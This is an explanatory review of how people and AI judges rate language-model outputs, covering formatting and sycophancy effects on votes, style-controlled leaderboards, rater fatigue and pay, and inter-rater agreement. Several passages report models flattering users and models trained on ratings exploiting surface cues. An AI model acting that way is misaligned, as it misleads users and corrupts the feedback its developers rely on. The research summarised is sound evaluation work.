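Layout matters too, though its effect is harder to isolate. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare anonymous models. After they controlled for other formatting and for which models wrote the answers, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, enough to turn an even contest into about 54% to 46%. When they also controlled for length and language, the figure fell to 11%, because long answers tend to contain more bold text.

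The association was much weaker in longer conversations. Bold text was associated with 30% higher odds of winning when people voted after one exchange, and 7% higher odds when they voted after several. Voters may rely less on layout once they have seen more of a model's work. But people choose whether to continue a conversation, so those who continued may already have differed from those who stopped.

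### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

Agreement with the rater's view is a hard cue to study, because the rater may be right. Sycophancy is AI researchers' term for a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users when it shouldn't.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness data that Anthropic had collected from crowd workers. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and a regression estimated how much each feature affected the workers' choice. No feature changed the chance that workers would choose an answer by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs consistently had one of the largest effects, though being truthful also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

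In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same data to see whether the agreement was appropriate. The winning answer agreed with the user more than the losing one did in 35.5% of pairs and less in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site that works like Compar:IA, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries.

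The preference for the more agreeable answer was often strongest when the user's claim was valid. In Anthropic's data, that answer had an advantage of 14.5 points when the user had made a valid factual claim. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the more agreeable answer had an advantage of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and a slight disadvantage in Community Alignment. An AI grader made all these classifications, and it had matched human labels on about 92% of test items.

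Experiments suggest a clearer preference for sycophancy when people discuss their own lives. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people talked to a model about a real conflict they had been in. Half talked to a sycophantic version, and on average they rated its answers 9% higher in quality than the other half rated theirs, even though its advice may have been worse. They also trusted the model more and were more convinced that they had been right in the conflict.

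However, people may prefer a sycophantic model without thinking its advice is more useful. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging model, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

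*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. On a test of common misconceptions in which a user pressed for the wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first ended up right on 81.9% of questions, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version. In a separate test, 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should be standard, with one of the versions. The accuracy-first version averaged 3.66 out of 5 for respectfulness, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version, and its users were the least satisfied.

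The policy questions had no agreed answer, so these participants were not choosing wrong answers over right ones. The instructions changed the model's manner as well as its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked how it disagreed. Naveed and Fain acknowledge both limitations.

People also seem to want only so much flattery. In that study, the sycophantic versions did no better than the one without special instructions, which was already fairly agreeable. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), ratings rose as replies went from critical to supportive, then fell when the support became excessive. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), people chose the sycophantic answer about half the time, while AI judges chose it 75–85% of the time, so replacing human raters with AI judges could make this bias worse.

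### Correcting rankings for style

Models trained on ratings can learn to exploit these cues, as happened with OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, and a leaderboard based on votes may reward them for it. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, tries to correct for this with style control, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced. The ranking normally comes from a Bradley–Terry model. This gives each AI model a strength β and predicts that A beats B with probability σ(β_A − β_B), where σ is again the logistic function. Style control adds four terms:

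P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Each z is the difference between the two answers in length, headings, bold text or lists. LMSYS divides this difference by the two answers' total, so that 20 extra words count for more when the answers are short, and then standardizes the result. The regression estimates the models' strengths and the style effects (γ) together from the votes. These strengths are meant to show how the models would rank if they all wrote in the same style.

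In the 2024 votes, length had a coefficient of 0.249, and no other feature had a coefficient above 0.031. Between two equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of the time. With style control, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Style control became Arena's default view in May 2025. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emoji and emotional tone.

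The adjustment can be much larger on newer leaderboards. On Compar:IA's live ranking in July 2026, it moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. In the *RSI Arena* votes, Huang and colleagues found that the model trained by NVIDIA led the best agent-trained model by 21 points before the adjustment and was level with it afterwards.

It is difficult to show that these changes are corrections. Zilinskas and colleagues compared Compar:IA's rankings with seven capability benchmarks, which don't depend on votes. If formatting had merely misled voters, removing its effect should have brought the ranking closer to the benchmarks. Instead, the unadjusted ranking was slightly closer to all seven. On the broadest benchmark, its rank correlation was 0.717, against 0.703 for the adjusted ranking. None of the differences was statistically clear, and the benchmarks did not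 cover some of the models whose ranks had changed most.

The regression can remove real quality. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that is longer and better because it sets out its reasoning. Arena says its later extension has the same problem, since a positive tone may go with better answers.

The regression also doesn't correct for anything it has no term for, including a persuasive false argument. If two answers have the same length and formatting, every z is zero, and the regression attributes the whole vote to the strength of the two AI models. A false argument that wins votes therefore raises its model's score even under style control. Adding a term for persuasiveness would not solve this, because good arguments are persuasive too.

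Sharma and colleagues tested how well people resist such arguments. They collected 266 common misconceptions and asked crowd workers to choose between an answer that explained the mistake and one that argued for it. To make the false answers convincing, they generated 4,096 for each misconception and used a reward model to select the best. The workers could not look anything up. The misconceptions were stated by someone else, so flattery played no part. The workers usually preferred the truthful answer, but did so less often when the misconception was harder to recognise as false.

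### When is a style effect an error?

One reply is that clarity and tone are part of an answer's quality. Numbered steps help someone repair a tap more than a dense paragraph does, so a rater who prefers the steps has made no mistake. Zilinskas and colleagues cite an analysis of 103 studies in which headings, emphasis and similar signals helped people learn on average. Even a confident tone is useful if the model is confident only when it is likely to be right, and correcting for style would then make the ratings worse.

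Zilinskas and colleagues call for an experiment that varies the format at random and keeps the content fixed, to find out whether style itself changes votes. *Judging the Judges* (2026) includes a very small one, in which two people each judged 30 pairs of formatted and plain text. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time, but with only 60 verdicts, that is too close to an even split to mean much. Four of the five AI judges chose it more often than the people did, by 17 to 40 percentage points.

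But people might choose the formatted version because it is easier to use. To find out whether style causes errors, an experiment also has to vary correctness. Researchers could write a correct and a wrong version of each answer, present each version in plain and polished form, and ask raters separately whether the answer is correct and how much they like it. If polish affects only how much they like it, the effect is a matter of taste. If polish helps them follow the content, they should accept more of the correct answers and fewer of the wrong ones. If they accept more of the wrong answers when those are polished, that would mean they are mistaking style for correctness.

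Polish could also make raters accept more correct answers and more wrong ones. Suppose it raises their acceptance of correct answers from 80% to 90%, and of wrong answers from 30% to 45%. The difference between the two rates would fall from 50 to 45 points, and that difference determines how well ratings separate good models from bad. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* found that longer explanations made people more confident in the model's answers but no better at telling which ones were right.

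## How do fatigue, time limits and pay affect ratings?

Even raters who don't trust polished writing need time and attention to find errors. Tired raters get worse as a session goes on and recover after a break. Raters who almost never see an error stop expecting one, and may miss the next even when they are rested. A tight time limit affects ratings from the first item, because raters who can't read everything judge by length, layout and tone instead. Paying per item can have the same effect without a time limit, because every minute of checking lowers a rater's hourly pay.

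Fatigue, time limits and pay can all raise the false approval rate. They can also lead raters to choose the answer that takes the least thought, which may be the middle of a scale, the label they gave last time, or "accept".

### Accuracy over the course of a session

There is little direct evidence on how the performance of people who rate language models changes over a session. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that preference datasets usually omit raters' working time, breaks and workload. They suspect that strain shifts what raters prefer. Raters who work under the same conditions might then shift in the same direction, in which case hiring more of them would not average out the error. So far this is a hypothesis with proposed tests.

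In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students each compared 60 pairs of long model-written stories, taking a median of 5.2 minutes per pair. Their pace stayed steady, but three reported fatigue, and one of those three thought it would have changed their ratings. The comparisons had no right answers, so the study could not show whether accuracy fell.

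Signs of decline are clearer in simpler labelling tasks. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses records of people who each labelled 200 images in a row. They averaged 94.9% accuracy, but one person was almost perfect for about 120 images and then got much worse. The paper chose this person to illustrate drift, so the case shows only that such a decline can happen.

For *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled about 3,500 Setswana tweets as positive, negative or neutral over roughly ten weeks. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two students also gave increasingly long runs of the same label, which suggests that they were labelling without much thought. Faster labelling does not seem to explain the decline, because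 the students sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement held steady.

Timing was the best predictor of agreement. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of one another, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that coursework deadlines made the students spread out their later work. But students who label the same tweet in the same minute may be sitting together, so conferring could partly explain the near-perfect agreement.

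Crowd workers on short tasks have been much steadier. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) analysed nine million image annotations. In a nine-month project, workers who completed at least 100 image-description tasks were 97.9% accurate when they started and 96.6% when they stopped. However, the tasks took only about four minutes, and workers could leave whenever they liked.

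The best evidence on how accuracy changes during a session comes from medical image reading. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues reanalysed six radiology experiments in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (2014). In one, doctors looked for lung nodules in 100 CT scans, and the share of nodules they detected fell by 41 percentage points over the session. Among scans that contained nodules, they rated 10% as "definitely no nodule" in the first 25 cases and 41% in the last 25. Half of the scans contained nodules, so rarity can't explain the fall. Detection fell by only 8 points over 100 chest X-rays, and it rose by 15 points in sessions of 27 mammograms.

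A much larger study of real screening found no such decline. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) covered 360 experts who examined mammograms from more than a million women in England. The experts were as likely to detect a cancer late in a run of 200 cases as at the start. They also raised fewer false alarms as the run went on, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%.

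These experts chose their own pace and breaks, whereas the CT scans scrolled past at a fixed speed. Control over the work may protect accuracy, although the studies differed in many other ways. A typical mammogram case also took only 36 seconds. Earlier laboratory work, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues review in the 2014 paper, found steeper declines when a task strains memory and its targets don't stand out. A rater looking for a contradiction between pages 3 and 17 of a report faces both conditions.

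### When errors are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 old mammograms to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Half of the added cases showed cancer, but they were so few that cancer made up only about 1% of all the cases the radiologists read. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read just those 100 cases in one sitting, so that half of what they saw was cancer, they missed 12%.

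The radiologists' false alarms fell from 27% when cancer was common to 20% when it was rare, though this change was not statistically significant. When people expect to find nothing, they tend to search for less time and want stronger evidence before they report a problem. This is often sensible, but it can make ratings less informative. If we treat a healthy mammogram as a correct output and a cancer as a wrong one, the radiologists accepted 73% of correct outputs and 12% of wrong ones when errors were common, and 80% and 30% when errors were rare. The difference between the two rates fell from 61 points to 50, so ratings like these would be worse at distinguishing good models from bad ones.

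The comparison is imperfect because the radiologists knew that the later session was an experiment. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* did not find the effect in a medical search task, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Whether raters of text behave like radiologists is largely untested. If they do, the same raters will overlook a larger share of a model's errors as the model improves.

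### Time pressure and payment by the item

*Pander Score* (2026) provides direct evidence of skimming. In the study, 99 crowd workers judged how strongly models' answers endorsed particular claims. A typical item had 340 words, which takes about 82 seconds to read at 250 words a minute, but the median worker spent 49 seconds on each. Workers completed 71% of the 1,883 ratings in less than the estimated reading time, even though the interface made them wait for a quarter of that time before they could answer. Only 45% of the ratings came from people who passed both attention checks.

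A worker paid a fixed amount per item earns 67% more an hour by spending 49 seconds on each item instead of 82. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that raters under time pressure settle for judging by surface features. It recommends realistic time allowances and pay that doesn't penalise careful work.

A fast rater can still be careful. The fastest reader in the story study took a median of 108 seconds per pair, or roughly 500 words a minute. A strict time cut-off would have discarded this student's ratings, but the researchers kept them because the student was a professional reader and worked at a steady pace. Removing them would have moved the overall result by 2 to 4 points, about as much as removing those of several slower readers.

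### Why stronger models make the work harder

Developers now ask models for long reports as well as short answers. The table compares the work of rating 500 of each, with one rater per item. The reading speed is the one used in *Pander Score*, and the other figures are assumptions.

| | Short answers | Long reports |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 100 words | 5,000 words |
| Reading time at 250 words a minute | 24 seconds | 20 minutes |
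| Claims to check, at 2 minutes each | 1 | 30 |
| Time to weigh the result and decide | 36 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Total time per item | 3 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Total time for 500 items | 25 hours | 750 hours |
| Share of claims that are false | 1 in 10 | 1 in 300 |
| False claims in the whole set | 50 | 50 |
| Rating time per false claim | 30 minutes | 15 hours |

The estimate for short answers may be too low, since raters in *ProactBench* (2026) took a median of about four minutes to judge a model's conversation. The time for reports is realistic for expert work, since experts in GDPval, OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks, needed about an hour per comparison. If the claims are harder to verify and each takes four minutes, rating the reports would take 1,250 hours.

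The two sets contain the same number of false claims, but someone rating reports for six hours a day would encounter one only every two and a half days. The radiologists missed more cancers when cancers were rare. If a developer allowed 75 hours for all 500 reports, raters would also have only nine minutes for each, less than half the time needed to read it once.

### Raters who use AI covertly

When rating a report takes 90 minutes, raters have an obvious reason to paste it into a chatbot and copy the verdict. If enough of them do, a study meant to compare AI feedback with human judgement partly compares one model with another.

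Most of the evidence on covert AI use concerns written answers, not ratings. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed workers using language models. Among researchers with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed it, perhaps because they had run more studies or knew better what to look for. Earlier studies cited in the paper estimated that around a third of crowd workers use AI for writing tasks. The share who use it to rate outputs may differ.

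The researchers who noticed AI use mostly did so from an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion, and only five used detection software. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably tell authentic written answers from AI-assisted ones. AI use is even harder to detect in ratings, because a click on "answer A" leaves no text to examine.

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes looking at patterns across workers instead. The researcher has language models label some of the same items, then checks whether the workers' answers still correlate once those labels are taken into account. Two workers who read an output should share some judgements that the models' labels don't predict, whereas two who copied a chatbot should not. The method has mathematical guarantees that depend on assumptions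 about how workers cheat. It may also become less useful as models overtake raters, because honest raters will then have less to add to the models' labels, apart from mistakes the raters share.

### How well the remedies work

The radiology results give some support for shorter sessions, since detection fell significantly in two of the three longest sets and in neither of the two shorter ones. But the sets also differed in the kind of image they used. In the 2024 screening study, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues argue against fixed limits and recommend that experts work without interruption for as long as they choose. So letting raters of long reports control their own pace and breaks is probably a better starting point than fixing the session length. It won't help with rare errors or with raters who hurry because of how they are paid.

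Attention checks mainly catch people who have stopped reading. The image labeller whose accuracy collapsed passed only 6 of 10 checks, but *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* describes two other labellers whose accuracy drifted even though they passed their checks. AI-generated answers can also pass standard checks.

Hata and colleagues randomly assigned 1,134 crowd workers to different standards for rejecting poor work. Stricter standards did not make people work more carefully, although weaker workers tended to leave. A worker's accuracy on the first five tasks predicted their accuracy at the end with an average error of 3.4%, so choosing raters well may achieve more than threatening to reject poor work. Choosing them this way requires test items with known answers, which are expensive to produce for long reports.

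Laboratory studies of visual search provide some support for accuracy bonuses. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned a higher reward, but rarity affected performance more than reward did. Accuracy bonuses also require known answers. Paying raters for agreeing with one another would avoid that requirement but reward them for guessing the popular answer.

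The rare-error effect has proved hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier set of seven attempted remedies. Only one, giving people bursts of frequent targets with feedback, helped them find more rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra test cases led to no more detected cancers than having two people read each mammogram.

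Practice seems to improve raters' work. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) had raters judge whether model-written summaries were faithful to their sources, and in audits the quality of their work rose over successive rounds. The auditor was a project lead from the raters' own team, so the check was not independent. Fact-checkers have also improved with practice, which is a reason to keep the same raters across projects.

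Developers can also ask people to judge fewer items. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing which items people should rate to measure how well an AI judge agrees with them. The method draws 20 random samples and keeps the one on which the judge's agreement with other models is closest to its agreement with them on the full set. This reduced the number of human ratings needed by 32.5%, a useful saving when some medical specialists charge up to $500 an hour.

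Without such a method, a smaller sample gives a less precise result. With 75 hours, raters could spend nine minutes on each of 500 reports or 90 minutes on each of 50. Suppose that 80% of the reports are correct, and that hurried raters accept 95% of the correct ones and 70% of the wrong ones. They will approve about 90% of the reports, with a standard error of 1.3 points, so their result will be precise but 10 points too high. If careful raters made no mistakes, their result would be right on average, with a standard error of 5.7 points. This estimates the model's accuracy better, but 50 reports per model are far too few to distinguish two models that differ by a few points.

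## What does disagreement between raters tell us?

Raters often disagree when they are tired or hurried, but rested and careful raters disagree too. One rater may know something the other doesn't, the instructions may allow two readings, or the raters may want different things from the output. Developers can reduce some of this disagreement, but whatever better rating would not remove belongs in the results.

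### Four causes of disagreement

Carelessness produces random disagreement, as when a rater misreads a sentence or clicks the wrong button. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) traces it to temporary states such as inattention and fatigue. A careless rater may well give a different verdict on a second pass, so researchers can look for carelessness by repeating some items. Feedback and better working conditions reduce carelessness, and extra raters help average out the errors it causes.

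When raters disagree because some know more than others, they would disagree again if they repeated the work. If a pharmacist rejects a dose that a layperson accepts, the pharmacist is probably right, and counting both verdicts equally gives the pharmacist's too little weight. Developers can choose raters who know the subject, or let a rater who sees a problem explain it to the others.

Raters can disagree without any of them being mistaken if a criterion can be read in more than one way. In *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), a test of how well models spot money laundering, three people judged 28 of the models' explanations. On one criterion, a language-processing specialist passed 54% of them, a senior anti-money-laundering rater 68% and a junior one 96%. The language specialist failed explanations that judged an illicit transaction to be legitimate. The other two gave credit for the warning signs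 a model had identified, even if it reached the wrong conclusion. The developer could add a sentence to the rubric to specify which reading raters should use.

Raters can also hold different values. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three mental-health experts scored models' answers. The intraclass correlation, the estimated share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers, was 0.27 overall and 0.09 for boundaries and ethical disclaimers. The experts disagreed most on the items with the highest stakes, and the paper attributes this to their different clinical frameworks. The correlation alone can't establish that, because it would also be low if the answers were all about equally good. But if one clinician scores an answer 1 on principle and another scores it 5, an average of 3 represents neither view. A developer should report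 the split and say who the raters were.

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), which draws on interviews and earlier research, recommends retraining or removing raters who ignore instructions, and rewriting instructions that leave too much to personal opinion. Retraining someone who sensibly interpreted a vague instruction wastes effort, because the instruction will still be vague for the next rater. Rewriting also has a drawback where raters' values differ, since they then agree partly because the developer has chosen the values for them.

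Comparing agreement across criteria can help identify why raters disagree. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four people rated models' behaviour day by day, for a total of 449 days. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a statistic related to kappa), was 0.76 on how far a model had recognised the delusion but 0.17 on whether to flag a referral. One rater flagged 38% of the days and another flagged 6%. Since the same people rated both criteria, general carelessness is an unlikely explanation, and the definition of a referral is a more likely source of the disagreement.

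### How well do raters of specialist work agree?

Recent studies of specialist work report very different levels of agreement between raters. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026), raters decided whether later astronomy papers had answered research questions that various systems had generated from earlier papers. In *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), military planners marked models' planning briefs against a list of pass-or-fail requirements.

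Three other studies cover finance. Analysts in *FinResearchBench II* (2026) checked reports against rubrics, and graders in *FrontierFinance* (2026) scored AI agents' work on long financial tasks. In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) had experts audit the grading of spreadsheets that agents had built to value companies.

| Study and task | Raters | Statistic | Agreement |
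|---|---|---|---|
| Mao: what became of a research question | One non-expert and one professional annotation team, 90 items | Cohen's kappa | 0.17 |
| *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*: answers on mental health | Three mental-health experts | Intraclass correlation | 0.27 |
| Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues: requirements for a planning brief | Four military planners, 190 items | Fleiss' kappa (for more than two raters) | 0.42 |
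| *FinResearchBench II*: rubric items for financial reports | Three financial analysts, 4,052 items | Mean Cohen's kappa | 0.62 (81% raw agreement) |
| Lu and colleagues: rubric items for company valuations | Three experts, 460 items | Weighted kappa | 0.85 (89.4% raw agreement) |
| *FrontierFinance*: scores for financial tasks | Financial graders | Correlation | 0.986 |

These figures can't be compared directly. James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus* that each statistic makes different assumptions. For example, weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. A correlation ignores constant differences in severity, so a grader who always scores ten points lower than a colleague still correlates perfectly with that colleague.

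Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when almost every item gets the same label. On another criterion in *AMLworld-Compact*, the three raters were unanimous on 27 of 28 items, yet their kappa was −0.01. They had passed nearly everything, so the agreement expected by chance was 97.6%, and their actual agreement was no higher.

In the astronomy study, two raters read only abstracts and chose among four labels: answered, partially addressed, posed but still open, and not addressed. They gave the same label less than half the time. One rater was a non-expert, so the result does not show that astronomers disagree with one another. Mao blames the labels, which left raters to decide how sceptical to be about whether a question had been "substantially" resolved. That is plausible, but unequal expertise could have the same effect, and one pair of raters is not enough to separate the two effects.

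The planners in *MA-Bench* all had the same military planning credential, so differences in expertise probably explain less of their disagreement. They still split two against two on 26 of the 190 items. Some of the disagreement came from the wording. Some items described a mistake, so a "pass" meant the brief had made that mistake, and the planners' notes show that this caused confusion. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues later corrected thirteen such items.

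The experts found it easier to agree in the valuation audit because Lu and colleagues had already removed the most contentious decisions. Code checked, for example, whether the balance sheet balanced. Numerical rules, mostly derived from professional practice, covered disputed quantities such as the discount rate. The experts judged only the remaining qualitative criteria, such as whether a revenue forecast followed real economic drivers. Each criterion came with written descriptions of failing, passing and excellent work, and the experts could look for evidence in the spreadsheet and its memo. Even so, agreement fell from 91.2% on the most mechanical of these criteria to 82.9% on valuation.

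Professionals agree far less when they produce the valuation themselves. Lu and colleagues took spreadsheets that different analysts had built for the same company and graded each against another as if it were the answer key. The median score was 0.33, meaning that in the median comparison only a third of the quantities fell within the usual tolerances. None of the 14 comparisons of share price based on the same year's accounts came within 10%.

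The 89.4% therefore shows that experts can apply this rubric consistently, which is much easier than agreeing on what a company is worth. Developers can nearly always raise agreement by asking narrower questions, but the answers may then leave out what users care about most. In OpenAI's GDPval, experts compared whole pieces of work and agreed 71% of the time.

### Why forcing one answer can select the wrong AI judge

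Even a careful rater may find two answers reasonable for the same item. For example, a comment can be toxic if its author meant it seriously and harmless if it was a joke between friends. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. Most rating tasks make the rater choose one answer, so the rating doesn't show that the other was also acceptable.

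Suppose ten people rate whether a comment is toxic. Two would accept only "toxic", three would accept only "not toxic", and five would accept either. If those five all choose "not toxic" when they must pick one, the vote is eight to two for "not toxic", and that becomes the reference label.

Now suppose that A, an AI judge, would accept either answer but chooses "toxic" when forced to pick one, while judge B accepts only "not toxic". Researchers who check the judges against the reference label, "not toxic", will mark A wrong and B right. But seven of the ten people consider "toxic" a reasonable answer, so a moderator who wants to remove any comment that most people could reasonably call toxic would be better off with A.

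Guerdan and colleagues propose collecting a response set instead, in which each rater marks every answer they consider reasonable. In the example, 70% of people include "toxic" and 80% include "not toxic", so the comment's label is the pair (0.7, 0.8). Judge A's pair is (1, 1) and judge B's is (0, 1). The squared differences from the comment's label add up to 0.13 for A and 0.53 for B, so A is closer to the human ratings. Whoever uses the judge can then decide how to treat borderline comments.

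Guerdan and colleagues compared two ways of choosing an AI judge across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges chosen for matching forced answers, where raters had to pick one option, performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen for matching response sets, where raters could pick every option they thought reasonable. In a toxicity task with eight judges, the judge that best matched people's response sets ranked seventh when the researchers used forced answers.

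However, they had no human response sets because the existing datasets contained only forced answers. They simulated the missing information by varying how often a person who chose one answer would also have accepted the other. The 31% is therefore what the error could be under plausible assumptions. When few people would have accepted a second answer, comparing the full spread of forced answers worked nearly as well as using response sets.

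They also proved that forced answers alone cannot reveal the response sets unless the options cover every case. The simplest fix is to add a "maybe" or "tie" option and tell raters exactly when to use it. Where forced ratings already exist, collecting both forced and response-set ratings for about 100 items recovered most of the benefit in the simulations. Response sets may take raters more effort and so cost more.

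### How AI judges compare with physicians

*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset for comparing AI judges with physicians. The dataset, GRAND-ROUNDS, contains 9,217 scores that 11 physicians gave to answers written by clinicians and AI models. Eight models also scored answers using the same rubrics. Two scores counted as agreeing if they were within one point on a 0-to-5 scale, or within 10% of the maximum on other scales.

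| Task | Physicians with one another | Best AI judge with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses for published case conferences | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Diagnostic reasoning, 19-point rubric | 67% | 68% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Decisions about treatment and management | 95% | 84% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Consultation notes | 77% | 82% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Emergency-department diagnoses | 88% | 91% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

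The best AI judge did at least as well as the physicians on three tasks, but no single model did so on all five. On the 19-point rubric, Gemini reached 68%, while GPT-5 and Claude reached only 28–30%, so a researcher who had picked either of those two in advance would have had a poor judge. As in *SciFigQual-Bench*, the comparison also favours the AI judges, because it measures them against a reconciled or average score where one existed.

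The judges' average scores for the same answers differed by up to 17 percentage points, and no judge was consistently strict. Of the three leading models, Claude gave the lowest scores on the published cases and the highest on the emergency ones, so a single correction for severity would not work.

Buckley and colleagues also trained a smaller model on physicians' scores for 2 to 46 cases per task. This raised its agreement on the 19-point rubric from 46% to 61%, and it matched or exceeded agreement among physicians on three of the five tasks. But on the emergency cases, its weighted kappa fell from 0.68 to 0.60 even though its raw agreement rose. Because the trained model learned the preferences of the physicians who supplied the scores, it can show how that panel would have scored a new model, but not whether the panel was right.

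### Agreement is not accuracy

Taking a majority vote among several raters usually improves accuracy, provided their errors are independent and each is right more often than not. If each of five raters is right with probability p, the chance that at least three are right is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If five raters judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. If the outputs contain a misleading cue, such as a confident tone, that lowers each rater's accuracy to 45%, the majority is right only 41% of the time, which is worse than one rater alone. Adding raters widens the gap. With 25 raters, the majority is right 98% of the time without the cue and 31% with it.

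A stronger misleading cue can raise agreement between raters while lowering their accuracy. Two independent raters who are each right 70% of the time agree on 58% of yes-or-no questions. If a cue misleads them so badly that each is right only 20% of the time, they agree on 68%, because they usually make the same mistake. Someone who saw only the agreement figures would trust the misled raters more, even though the majority of five such raters is right only 6% of the time.

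Agreement between AI judges can also be uninformative. In the astronomy study, two leading models from different companies had a kappa of 0.60 with each other, but each had a kappa of only 0.21 with the professional annotation team. Mao points out that checking one model against the other would have made the AI judging look about three times as reliable as checking it against the human team did.

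People and models may share errors too. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models, now outdated, on 20 datasets of human judgements. When giving graded scores, the models agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts. The researchers suggest that non-experts and models may both rely on surface features, though they call this speculative.

### Combining several ratings

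Majority vote takes little effort and works well against carelessness, because independent slips tend to cancel out. It works badly when only a minority can see the problem. If one of five raters finds the invalid step in a proof, the proof passes by four votes to one. Majority vote also gives no verdict when raters are tied. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues could compare their AI judge with the planners' majority on only 164 of the 190 items, because the planners were evenly divided on the other 26. The judge matched the majority on 78% of the 164, but that figure excludes the hardest cases.

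In adjudication, the raters discuss their differences or a further expert decides. A rater who was alone in finding an invalid step can point it out to the others, so adjudication works well when disagreement comes from unequal expertise or simple oversights. However, it costs more than voting, and junior raters may defer to a senior colleague who is wrong. If the raters differ in their values, the final label mostly reflects the values of whoever settled the disagreement, so researchers should also keep the original ratings.

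Weighting by skill gives more influence to raters with better records. Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time and four crowd workers are each right 60% of the time, all independently. A majority vote with equal weights is right 79% of the time, which is worse than the expert alone. The best weight for each rater is proportional to log(p / (1 − p)), where p is that rater's accuracy. The expert's weight is then 2.20 and each crowd worker's is 0.41, so the expert outvotes all four together.

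Calculating these weights requires items with known answers. Without them, researchers may use agreement in place of accuracy. *Fin-RATE* (2026) adjusted the weights of several AI judges until their combined verdicts best matched human ratings of answers about company filings, reaching 89–90% agreement. If the human raters share an error, this method gives more weight to the AI judges that repeat it.

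Keeping the full distribution of labels means recording, for example, that raters split three to two, instead of storing only the majority label. This is the best choice when the criteria are unsettled or values differ, and it makes AI judges easier to assess. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found across 14 studies that models disagreed with people mostly on texts that people also disagreed about. Counting every such disagreement as a model error would be misleading, so researchers should report a judge's agreement with raters separately for unanimous and divided items.

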